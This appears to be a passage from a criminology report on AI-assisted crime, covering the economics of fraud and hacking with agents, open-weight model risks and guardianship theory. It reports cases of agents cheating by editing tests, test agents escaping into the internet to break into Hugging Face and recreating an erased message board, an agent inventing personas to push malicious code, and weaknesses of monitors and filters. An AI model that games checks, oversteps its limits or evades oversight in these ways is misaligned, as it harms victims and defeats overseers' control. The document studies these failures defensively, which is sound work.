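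Other offenders take over model servers that their owners have left unprotected. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected server and captured the instructions of an agent that uses such servers to plan attacks. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most were searches for usable servers or attempts to use stolen keys, so the figure measures interest in other people's models more than successful attacks.

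Bitsight found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply between February and August 2026. Members of Russian- and Chinese-language forums rank models by how readily they obey, and some remove the safety training themselves. But getting hosted models to break their rules was still the most popular topic, and discussion of it grew by about three-quarters, which suggests that many offenders still want hosted models. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to behaviour, because people discuss tools they never use, and those who have found one that works may have no reason to mention it.

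**Giving up.** Providers know least about this outcome, because someone who stops looks the same to them as someone who has moved elsewhere. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable, so they include many persistent groups and few people who tried once and stopped. Restriction partly succeeded against the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants, since naming them could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead, so the propaganda continued without its most dangerous element. For casual offenders, the best evidence still comes from attacks for hire. When one service lost PayPal, most of its PayPal customers did not switch to Bitcoin.

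### What a provider sees and what it misses

An invented example shows how misleading a provider's own figures can be. Suppose a group of users would cause 1,000 units of harm in a year through one provider's model, and the provider bans them all. Those responsible for 300 units stop, those responsible for 500 move to tools that are half as effective, and those responsible for 200 return under new names.

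| What the users do | Harm without the ban | Harm after the ban | Harm the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to tools half as effective | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| Return to the same provider | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 200 |

The provider sees harm fall by 80%, but the real fall is 55%. If the provider did not recognise the people who returned, it would see a fall of 100%.

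Let r be the share of the harm that returns to the provider, m the share that moves elsewhere, and e the effectiveness of the new tool compared with the old one. Then:

Fall the provider sees = 1 − r

Real fall = 1 − r − (m × e)

The fall the provider sees exceeds the real fall by m × e, here 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points. The provider cannot observe m or e, and e rises as open-weight models improve. If the alternative tools became 90% as effective (e = 0.9), the real fall would be only 35%, while the provider would still see a fall of 80%.

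The example also shows why a provider may overestimate how much its improvements reduce harm. Suppose it keeps out half of the people who return, and those people also move to tools half as effective. The harm it can see falls by half, from 200 to 100, but total harm falls by only a ninth, from 450 to 400.

No single provider can correct these figures, because each sees only its own users. Victims cannot correct them on their own either, because a bank that receives a fraudulent payment request usually does not know whether a model wrote it, or which one. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit with propaganda, since it can see people prepare it but cannot see them spread it.

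Providers could count how many banned users appeared at other companies if they pooled their ban records in a common format, with dates and some protected way of matching accounts. Resellers would also have to take part, because one account may conceal many customers. In one case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated people, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

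That would still leave out open-weight models on private machines. To detect their effects, researchers would need banks, security companies and police to report frauds and intrusions in enough detail to reveal a change after a large ban. Ideally, providers would also tighten their restrictions at different times in different countries, so that some countries could serve as a control group. Decoys could also help, as they did with attacks for hire. Symantec's decoy suggests that a network of fake model servers could record part of the trade in hijacked models.

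### Safeguards inside open-weight models

None of the controls above works on an open-weight model in private hands, so any safeguard has to be in the model itself. Ordinary safety training provides little protection, as the tests of GLM-5.3 showed. Researchers have therefore recently tried to prevent models from ever learning the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The filtered models were as good as unfiltered ones at unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. Earlier methods, applied after training, had failed much sooner. The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone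 supplies it, for example through a search tool.

Removing dangerous material from training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model. Hacking ability is harder to separate from other abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and few people would want an open-weight model that could not program. Moonshot claims to have reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the value of that reduction depends on how much of those abilities an attacker could restore with further training.

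OpenAI ran such a test on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they trained the model, before its release, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The trained version still performed worse than OpenAI's hosted o3 model, and in biology it was only slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI took this as a reason to release gpt-oss. Such a test gives a developer some idea of the worst that could happen while the developer can still withhold the model, though the test doesn't directly protect anyone.

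### Buying time

If safeguards inside open-weight models remain weak, restricting hosted models can only delay misuse. The delay is roughly the time open-weight models take to match hosted ones, which is three to seven months depending on the measure. If a developer limits a model to vetted users in January, most offenders will lack its capabilities until an equally capable open-weight model appears, perhaps in the summer.

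Restrictions may also lengthen the lag, because some developers of open-weight models train them on the outputs of hosted ones. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which the public cannot use, but it attributes distillation campaigns against its generally available models to seven Chinese companies. Filtering only questions about hacking would not be enough to stop developers from copying dangerous abilities this way. In Anthropic's research, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the answers contained little about either subject.

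The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued that governments and companies should use this time to strengthen defences against the coming misuse, rather than try to stop the capability from spreading. Stopping the spread altogether would, in her view, require ever more intrusive control over computers and software as the capability became cheaper to reproduce.

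Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, is the clearest attempt to restrict access to an AI model. The company gave its model Mythos Preview to makers of important software before any comparable model was widely available. Anthropic reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

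These results show that the delay can be useful, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software might take years while AI would advance substantially within months, and later warned that cheap models with powerful hacking abilities were "around the corner". The delay may therefore be long enough to protect a few widely used programs that update themselves but too short to protect hospital equipment and factory controllers that owners seldom update. In August, the company announced $35 million in credits to help volunteers and others secure open-source software, which suggests that it also sees repairs as a bottleneck.

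### Is it worth restricting release?

The strongest reason to restrict a capable model is that publishing its files is irreversible. A provider that finds a serious problem with a hosted model can suspend access and strengthen the filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a downloaded file. Withholding a model also stops some casual offenders while they have no easy alternative.

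However, defenders also need open-weight models, which they can run on sensitive data without sending it to anyone and use for security work without asking a company's permission. If one developer withholds its model weights, another may release a similar model a few months later, so withholding them may only delay access until then.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what offenders can already do with tools such as search engines and hosted models. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had not made this comparison, so the evidence was too weak to establish how much risk open models added.

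That criticism was reasonable in early 2024, but models can now do things a search engine cannot, as when GLM-5.3 turned a published Firefox security fix into a working attack. It is still useful to compare a model with what attackers can already use. When Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' results, it found that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also produce the one attack that Fable 5 had demonstrated. Getting past Fable's filters in that way had therefore given an attacker almost nothing new, and cutting off every user for nearly three weeks to prevent it was disproportionate. This was Anthropic's own analysis of a restriction that had lost it business, but comparing Fable 5 with other available models was the right test.

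Judging marginal risk one release at a time can also mislead. Each new model looks slightly more dangerous than the last, and once it is public, it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Ten releases that each made attackers 5% more effective would together make them 63% more effective, although no single release would have seemed worth stopping.

The effect of restricting access to AI models probably differs by crime. Restricting hosted models does little to prevent scam messages, because open-weight models can already write convincing ones. For intrusion, it delays attackers by months, which is valuable if software makers use the time to fix the flaws that attackers would otherwise find. Biological defences such as new vaccines and better surveillance usually take longer to build, so a delay of a few months is less likely to be enough. The case for keeping dangerous biological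 knowledge out of open-weight models is therefore stronger than the case for trying to remove their ability to hack.

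## How AI agents change the offender's effort, risk and reward

Once an offender has a capable agent, whether he pays for it, steals access or downloads an open-weight model, prevention has to make the crime itself less worthwhile. An agent makes some parts of a crime far easier but barely changes the rest, so it weakens some preventive measures much more than others.

### The offender's sum

For a single attempt, we can write the offender's choice as a sum:

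Expected profit = (p × G) − C − (q × F)

Here p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance that the attempt gets the offender caught, and F is the penalty, expressed in money. Few offenders do this arithmetic, and they may misjudge every term, but someone who keeps losing money on a fraud will probably give it up.

Suppose a fraud succeeds on 1% of its targets and brings in $500 each time. Ignoring the risk of capture for now, each attempt brings in $5 on average. If writing to a target and answering the replies takes $10 of the offender's time, he loses an average of $5 per attempt. If an agent does the same work for $0.50 of computing, he makes $4.50. If defenders then cut the success rate to 0.05%, each attempt brings in only $0.25 on average, and he loses money again.

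The fraud breaks even when the success rate p equals C/G. That is 2% for the person working by hand and 0.1% for the one with an agent, so defenders have to push the success rate twenty times lower to make the fraud unprofitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that intruders can tolerate a very low success rate if they can afford enough attempts, and that computing keeps getting cheaper.

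The next table compares the agent with a more practised fraudster, who needs only $4 of labour per attempt and so makes a small profit working by hand.

| Measure | By hand ($4 per attempt) | With an agent ($0.50 per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 profit | $4.50 profit |
| A nuisance doubles the work | $3.00 loss | $4.00 profit |
| Success falls from 1% to 0.05% | $3.75 loss | $0.25 loss |
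| The gain falls from $500 to $25 | $3.75 loss | $0.25 loss |

A longer form, a puzzle or a forced wait between attempts makes fraud unprofitable for someone who works by hand, because his time is valuable and he gets tired. The same measure costs a fraudster who uses an AI agent only another 50 cents. Reducing the gain from fraud works against both, and a bank could do this by holding payments long enough to recall most of the money.

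Limits on volume leave the profit on each attempt unchanged, so they don't appear in the table. They matter because the agent's advantage is that it can make many attempts. At $4.50 each, 10,000 attempts a month bring in $45,000, while 100 bring in $450, which may not cover the cost of fake accounts and a convincing website.

The fraudster also has to get the money out, usually through bank accounts lent by other people, known as money mules, who expect a share. If the mules and their recruiters kept 90% of the takings, the fraudster would get $50 from each success, and even the agent's attempts would only cover their costs. An agent may help him find mules, but it can't make their accounts much cheaper.

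Agents make slow investigations less of a deterrent, even if the police eventually catch as many people as before. Suppose the fraudster would regard a conviction as equivalent to losing $50,000, and each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to one. If an arrest would stop him partway through, that risk takes $5 off the value of each attempt and turns the agent's $4.50 profit into a $0.50 loss. But an agent might finish 10,000 attempts within days, before the police had identified anyone. He would then have about a 63% chance of conviction, worth an average loss of about $31,600, against profits of $45,000. He would still gain on average unless the penalty grew with the number of victims or a court took the money back.

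### What break-ins cost in 2026

Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from late September and succeeded at more than 100 companies, or about one attempt in twelve. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched the campaign through a control system that the hacker had accidentally left exposed. He estimated that the computing cost about $5,000, which works out to about $4 per attempt and $50 per success.

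A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours of probing. At $20 an hour, that much human work would cost $460, not counting failed attempts. The hacker had written fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions.

At these prices, he would need to make only $50 per break-in on average to cover his computing costs, but nobody has established whether he made anything. Reuters, which reported the story, could not determine how much data the agents took. The manufacturer Deere had found no sign that they reached sensitive information, and the SharkNinja site they entered held only product support information. But another hacker, whom Fagerland observed using the same software, stole a large collection of credit card data.

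The saving looks even larger in laboratory comparisons. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) reports on tests by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, in which agents completed advanced hacking challenges for less than $50 in model costs. Human researchers would typically have cost close to $100,000. The comparison covers only the technical work, not selling stolen data or avoiding arrest.

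Other campaigns have needed more human labour. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent found targets, obtained attack tools and launched attacks without help, but the attacks with a confirmed effect were those the hacker carried out by hand.

### Where offenders with agents still get stuck

Offenders' mistakes have revealed in more detail how they use agents. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyses instruction logs and other files that Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered from attackers' machines. In several cases, agents let offenders make attempts with almost no effort, but something else limited the results.

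One operator had an agent build and run a bulk-mail system for lists of tens of millions of addresses. The system queued far more mail than it could deliver. Its messages also failed a standard check on where they came from, and Gmail began limiting how many it would accept. The agent spent much of its time fixing faults its own earlier changes had caused.

Another operator, some of whose work may have been legitimate security testing, had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website. The agent kept going long after a person would have given up, but none of the passwords worked.

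A third operator used AI to build tools that collected passwords and other secrets from badly protected servers. The tools obtained data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on a list, or about 0.6%. That rate would probably have made the project hopeless for someone working by hand, but it was enough to be useful here. The operator had already collected 138 working logins for bulk-email services, which could send the next round of messages.

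Research on criminal forums also suggests that technical work is often not what holds offenders back. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) sorted about 175,000 discussions of AI on open forums from November 2022 to July 2026 by computer, then read a selection closely. Since January 2026, forum members have widely used AI to write ordinary software for their schemes. They commonly announce a finished project and then complain that they can't make money from it.

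Hughes and colleagues found that members used agents mainly for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts. Members also talked much more about buying racks of real mobile phones and routing traffic through home internet connections, which they needed to get round platforms' limits on how many accounts one device can run. This is good evidence that volume limits still impose costs, because offenders who use an agent to operate a thousand accounts still have to pay for the phones.

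There are also signs that offenders' use of AI is reducing their own opportunities. Romance fraudsters complained that potential victims had become warier of automated messages or preferred to talk to chatbots. Wider use of AI therefore seems to have lowered p for all of them. Some discussed moving to fewer, more personal conversations that would earn more from each victim, which raises G but also brings back some of the labour.

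These limits may not last, because agents have begun to take on later stages of crimes. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack, in which the attacker demands payment from a victim whose data or systems he controls. A single hacker used agents for most of it, including stealing the data and negotiating with the victim. Talos also found a set of tools that had broken into organisations over several months, mostly in Southeast Asia, without human involvement once a campaign had started.

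Some gains don't have to pass through a bank. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an attack in October on the coding platform OpenCode. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. A thief can also use stolen access to AI models directly. This reduces the thief's own computing costs to almost nothing, so nearly any success rate is profitable.

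Public bodies are worried about the same trends but have published less about how common they are. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* states that criminal misuse is "already here" and warns that agents may allow persistent, large-scale crime without human oversight. It describes what the institute plans to measure but does not estimate how many offenders use agents.

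### New offenders or faster ones?

A rise in attacks could mean that more people are attacking or that the same people are attacking more often. Warnings and small obstacles may deter newcomers, whereas a few prolific offenders are better targets for investigation, because each arrest would prevent more crime.

Most of the evidence so far suggests that AI helps existing offenders more than new ones. Biasini concludes that an attacker's prior skill largely determines what he can do with AI. Skilled attackers built sophisticated tools, while beginners built things that technically worked but that they could not improve or repair. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), skilled attackers benefited from automated searches for unknown software flaws, while beginners struggled to get beyond building their tools. Hughes and colleagues found the same divide on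 the forums, where beginners complained that AI produced little of use to them.

Several of the people in the Talos logs fit neither description neatly. The bulk mailer knew a lot about email but not much about programming. The operator who collected passwords from servers could run an intrusion but was a fairly weak developer. AI supplied the skill each lacked. Offenders like these may no longer need to hire a programmer or buy a finished tool, which would leave police with fewer accomplices to question and fewer sellers to shut down.

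Agents lowered the barrier to cybercrime, but they may have brought in few beginners because it was already low. Anyone could buy a denial-of-service attack for a few dollars or download a ready-made script long before AI models could write one. Hughes and colleagues also argue that many people join hacking forums for company and status, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

However, these researchers may be least likely to see the people AI has helped most, because a newcomer whose agent does everything has no reason to ask for help on a forum. Hughes and colleagues reply that if such methods worked well, they would expect someone to be selling them on the forums, and they found no real market for them. That argument is reasonable for the period up to July, but the campaign against 1,200 websites began in September. Nobody knows how experienced that hacker was, but his brief instructions set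 out the tactics he preferred, which suggests that he wasn't a complete beginner.

New offenders could still appear quickly, as they did after social media posts explained how to steal Hyundais and Kias. The nearest equivalent would be an agent that handled a fraud from the first message to the final payment, but the forum evidence suggests that agents do not yet handle the payment. Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could also create offenders by putting programmers out of work. These offenders would already have the skills that beginners lack.

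### Can prevention act on the agent itself?

If the agent chooses how to carry out a task, a preventive measure might influence the agent as well as its user. Criminologists have begun to test this with agents that break rules on their own. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no agent could pass every test honestly. The researchers told the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also that the task would be accepted when every test passed. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty one.

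Each model attempted every task under six conditions, for a total of 600 episodes. In half of the episodes, a notice stated that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The researchers also varied the pressure on the agent. Some instructions mentioned repeated failure and criticism, some threatened to shut the agent down, and the rest did neither.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. Across the five models, the audit notice reduced the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 65% reduction to a 2% increase. The effect was not statistically significant after Ozer and Nti corrected for testing four preregistered hypotheses (p = 0.093). They later added two more models, which makes the differences between models clearer.

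| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

The surveillance notice seems to have reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 but not by the other models. These comparisons were exploratory, so they need repeating. Qwen and DeepSeek cheated about as much with the notice as without it, although when they cheated, they considered the chance of detection far more often if they had seen it. In one episode, Qwen edited a test and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why. Ozer and Nti call the notice a weak guardian because it announces surveillance without limiting what the agent can do.

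A clearer rule worked much better. In a further 280 episodes with all seven models, the researchers added what they describe as one sentence, telling the agent that the specification took priority and that it should leave a contradictory test failing and report the conflict. No agent cheated. The two Claude models, which had not cheated before, account for 80 of those episodes, so only the other 200 could show an improvement. The five models in those 200 had cheated in 88% of the matching original episodes.

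This result was also exploratory. The addition clarified the rule, but it also gave the agent an honest way to finish by saying that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Both have counterparts in ordinary situational prevention, where a sign against littering works better with a bin beside it.

Pressure may matter too. Among the three original models that cheated, mentioning repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while threatening to shut the agent down made no difference. The overall effect of pressure was also not statistically significant after the correction.

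All this concerns agents whose users wanted the work done properly. It applies only indirectly to misuse, because a fraudster writes his agent's instructions and won't add a rule against fraud. A provider can build rules into a hosted model, but against a determined user these face the same difficulties as refusals. If he uses an open-weight model, nobody else can add rules. Clear rules could still prevent some offences that no user intended, such as a company's agent entering a system without permission because its instructions mentioned only the goal.

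### Which levers still work

AI agents weaken measures that increase an offender's effort more than those that increase risk or reduce reward. Puzzles, long forms and waiting times worked because people got bored, but an agent can often get through them for a few cents. Extra effort still deters offenders when it requires something scarce outside the computer, such as a real phone or a person willing to show their face at a bank.

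**Lowering the chance of success** still helps, but defenders have to lower it much further than before. A filter that stops nine fraudulent messages in ten would have ended the invented fraud for anyone working by hand. It would only remove the profit for a fraudster with an agent, who could restore it by finding slightly cheaper computing. Blocking a method completely, as a strong password did against 1.9 million guesses, is better than making it ten times harder.

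Limits on volume, gains and cashing out hold up best, because they don't depend on how the offender did the work. Volume limits work only if someone can recognise that many accounts belong to one person, and they inconvenience honest businesses that send a lot of mail or payments. Controls on cashing out do little against thieves who want computing power or secrets rather than money, and nothing to deter people who attack for political reasons or for fun.

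**The risk of punishment** depends on the person behind the agent, since the agent has no money or liberty to lose. A hacker in a country that won't extradite him may feel safe even if he leaves many records. For others, agents may increase the risk because they keep detailed records of their instructions and actions. Talos and Fagerland learned so much because offenders had left those records where others could find them.

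How well **warnings** work also depends on the person and whether he sees them. The British adverts about denial-of-service attacks appeared to young people who were searching for attack services themselves. If an agent does the searching, it may read the warning and continue without passing it on to its user.

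## Guardians, handlers and place managers for AI agents

A warning achieves little if the agent that reads it carries on and nobody can stop the agent. Criminologists sort the people who can stop an offence by what they look after. A guardian, such as an assistant at a jewellery counter, protects the target. A handler, such as a father who makes sure his son gets home on time, has influence over the potential offender. A place manager, such as the owner of a bar, controls the setting.

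Of these three roles, Cohen and Felson's original theory included only guardians. Felson added handlers in 1986, and John Eck added place managers in 1994 after studying drug markets. Sampson and Eck argue in *Super Controllers* (2008) that one effective person in any of these roles is enough to prevent a crime, or at least make it less likely. An offender who has escaped his handlers therefore still has to get past guardians and place managers.

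People in these roles vary in how hard they try to prevent crime. In *Those Who Discourage Crime* (1995), Felson expected owners, relatives and friends to be the most likely to step in, followed by employees assigned to prevent crime, other employees, and finally bystanders. An engineer at a cloud company who notices odd traffic from a customer's machine is in much the same position as a store accountant who passes a suspicious shopper, because nobody would blame either of them for doing nothing.

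### Being present and being capable

Felson thought that guardians often work simply by being there, as when a retired person at home deters a burglar. Elffers argues in *On preventive guardianship* (2023) that the presence of other people is the most important factor in preventing crime, and that most of us prevent crimes without realising it.

But some offenders carry on regardless, and a guardian then needs to do more. Reynald drew on interviews with 255 residents of 13 neighbourhoods in and around The Hague for *Guardians on Guardianship* (2010). She concluded that a capable guardian is willing to watch, can tell a likely offender from everyone else, and is willing to step in. Fifteen percent of the residents said they paid no attention to what happened on their street, and about two-thirds of them lived in high-crime neighbourhoods.

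Both views can be right about burglars, who see a light in a window and assume someone is watching. Presence probably matters less online, because an intruder usually can't see whether anyone is watching. An AI agent may also carry on even when it knows it is being watched. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a notice about a human auditor seemed to reduce cheating in only two of the five models that cheated.

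A guardian against agents therefore has to be capable as well as present. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) also make this distinction in *Deviant Machines*, a study of agents that broke rules on their own. Citing *The capable guardian in routine activities theory* (2013), by Hollis, Felson and Welsh, they ask whether someone in one of these roles could have intervened effectively, not just whether such a person existed.

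### Does the theory apply where people never meet?

Routine activity theory depends on offenders and targets meeting, and the criminologist Majid Yar argued in 2005 that the online world lacks the stable geography and regular schedules that such meetings require. A burglar has to be at the house while its owners are out, but a fraudster can send a message tonight that the victim reads next week.

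*Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) tested the theory on 9,161 people and six kinds of cybercrime. Online visibility clearly affected who became a victim. The target's value and technical guardianship, such as security software, made almost no difference. The results for personal guardianship, roughly people's own knowledge and caution, were mixed.

Lemieux and Abouzeid call this a partial vindication of the theory. That seems generous, since guardianship is the part of the theory that prevention relies on most. But the study does not show that security software is useless, because some people install it only after an attack, and it can't stop a fraudster who talks someone into handing over a password. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* reports mixed results across studies, including some that linked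 victimisation to digital literacy and awareness of online risks.

Most of the parties that could stop an AI agent are companies rather than individuals, so these studies don't settle how effective those companies would be. The roles still help identify who could intervene, even if the theory explains online crime less well than burglary.

### How much guardianship reduces crime

The best evidence that guardianship works comes from streets and car parks. *Effectiveness of Street Lighting in Preventing Crime in Public Places* (Welsh, Farrington and Douglas, 2021) pooled 17 studies and found that crime fell by 14% in areas with better lighting, compared with similar areas without it. Property crime fell, but violence did not fall significantly.

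It is less clear that the lights worked by making offenders easier to see. If they did, we would expect crime to fall mainly at night. Studies that counted both daytime and night-time crime found an 18% fall, while those that counted only night-time crime found a 3% fall that could easily be due to chance. Welsh and colleagues think lighting may work by making residents prouder of their area and more willing to look after it.

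Two American projects found much larger effects at night. In New York, researchers put up temporary lights at 40 of 80 high-crime public housing estates. Serious outdoor crime at night fell by 35% with no increase in arrests, according to the policy journal Vital City. Police1's *Can street lights reduce shootings?* reports that outdoor night-time crime fell by 15% after Philadelphia upgraded its street lights. These results fit the surveillance explanation better, though residents in Philadelphia also saw the new lights as a sign that their neighbourhoods mattered.

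Cameras provide a closer comparison for AI monitoring. A provider that logs everything its agents do but rarely reads the logs has the equivalent of an unwatched camera. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* includes a 2009 review in which cameras reduced crime by 16% overall and by 51% in car parks, with small and uncertain effects elsewhere. A 2019 review of 76 studies found that crime fell significantly where someone actively monitored the cameras but not where the cameras only recorded. Places that pay for operators may also take other precautions, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result supports the definition in *Guardianship for crime prevention*, by Hollis-Peel, Reynald and colleagues, which counts a camera as a guardian only if somebody is watching.

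There is much less evidence on place managers. Douglas and Welsh found only six studies of adequate quality on employees such as bus drivers and car park attendants, who watch over a place alongside their main job. They call the approach promising. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examines 17 systematic reviews of measures at particular places and describes the measures' usual effects as modest to moderate. A fall of about 15% in AI-assisted fraud would be worthwhile, but it would be far smaller than the fall in car theft that immobilisers achieved.

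### Who can see and stop an offender's agent

When a person commits a crime with an agent, both the person and the agent may have handlers. The person's handlers are family, friends and perhaps an employer. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the provider is its handler. The other parties mostly control a setting or protect a target. One of them is the software registry, a site where programmers download shared code.

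| Party and role | What it can see | What it can stop | If the agent runs on the offender's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider: handler of the agent | Requests, answers and the agent's use of tools | Individual requests, or the whole account | Sees and stops nothing |
| Cloud host: place manager | Payment details, computing use and network connections | Rented machines | Sees nothing, unless the offender rents machines for another part of the crime |
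| Software registry: place manager | New accounts and uploaded code | Registrations and harmful uploads | Unaffected |
| Bank: guardian of customers' money and manager of the accounts that receive it | Payments, new payees and account histories | Suspicious payments, by delaying or refusing them | Unaffected |
| Telephone company: place manager | Numbers, and the timing and volume of calls and texts | Numbers that make suspicious bulk calls | Unaffected, unless the offender uses an internet messaging service |
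| Defender of a network: guardian | Logins and activity on its own machines | Access to accounts and machines | Unaffected |

An offender who runs an open-weight model on his own computer avoids oversight by a model provider or cloud host. He also becomes the agent's only handler, which is worse than the agent having none, because he wants it to offend. His family and friends can still influence him, but they may notice little if the agent works overnight in a spare room.

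The remaining parties are all close to the victim, and each sees only part of the crime. Suppose someone sends a large payment to a new payee while on a long call from an unfamiliar number. The bank would have good reason to delay the payment if it knew about the call, but only the telephone company has that information.

### When the controls failed

Lemieux and Abouzeid applied the three roles to 18 documented incidents from 2026 in which agents did not follow their instructions or other rules. None involved a human attacker, so the incidents show how controls perform against agents rather than against criminals.

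The largest was the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing agents on hacking tasks when some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up without permission, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The handler, place manager and guardian all failed to stop the break-in. OpenAI was the agents' handler, but it had no monitor reading their reasoning during the tests. It has since said that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was also the place manager, and the test environment it ran let the agents make outside connections. Hugging Face was the guardian. Its security system linked the early signs into a recognisable attack but did not rate the alert urgent enough to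 call out the team on duty.

An OpenAI team had noticed problems in late May, but its warning did not lead to an adequate response. In early July, the company rebuilt the service the agents were using as a message board, which erased their messages. The agents set the board up again four days later. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this with displacement and recommend checking after every new control whether agents have found another route.

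In tests by the UK AI Security Institute later that month, people stopped what automatic controls had let through. The institute had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions the institute had not approved. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a maintainer (a programmer who looks after shared software) to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused it, and a member of the public also helped to prevent harm by running the code only in isolation.

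In Felson's terms, the maintainer had personal responsibility for the project, and the member of the public was a bystander. Both did well, which is encouraging, but an offender's agents could approach thousands of maintainers and would need only one to agree. In an incident during Anthropic's tests, a software registry did not stop an agent from publishing a malicious package, and 15 computers installed it.

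Developers and investigators chose which of these incidents to disclose, and the collection contains no cases in which the controls worked. It therefore can't show how often agents behave like this or how often guardians stop them. The theory also fits such cases rather too easily, since we can say after any successful attack that the guardian failed. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that technical explanations, such as badly configured tests and agents exploiting the way they were scored, account for much of the same evidence. They argue that the three roles also show how the failures were spread across several organisations.

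The lessons about guardians and place managers also apply to misuse, because Hugging Face's alert would have been just as ineffective if a criminal had sent the agents. The lesson about handlers applies less well, because OpenAI, unlike a criminal, wanted its agents to behave. The company found that its ordinary product safeguards reduced the problem a hundredfold.

### AI as a guardian

A guardian must first be willing to watch, and AI can help with this because it doesn't get bored. It can check every payment or login if the cost per check is low enough. Checking only a portion can delay detection. For example, an OpenAI monitor that read 20% of the samples from one training run took six weeks to catch a model writing itself instructions to hide its mistakes.

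Detection is harder. Some residents in Reynald's study said that you had to know a street well to recognise what was out of place. An automatic system can learn what is normal for each customer or network, but crimes are so rare that most of the alarms from even an accurate system will be false.

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine payments. Each day it will flag 900 frauds and nearly 100,000 genuine payments, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. Human staff couldn't investigate that many alerts and would soon learn to ignore them.

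A more capable AI model could examine each flagged payment in detail. If it correctly cleared 99% of the genuine payments and still flagged 90% of the frauds, staff would have about 1,800 alerts to deal with, 810 of them frauds. AI could help guardians most here, by making a careful second check practical. But the improvement depends on the two systems making different mistakes. If both flag the same unusual but honest customers, the second check will clear fewer genuine payments. Offenders can also use agents to learn which payments get through.

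The guardian then has to act, and Hugging Face's system failed at this step. OpenAI now requires its staff to pause any suspicious agent activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. A default like this helps against fast attacks because it doesn't depend on someone recognising the danger in time. But attackers could also exploit it by setting off false alarms to make a hospital shut down its own systems. Automatic responses should therefore start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a payment or locking one account.

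### Identifying agents to the sites they visit

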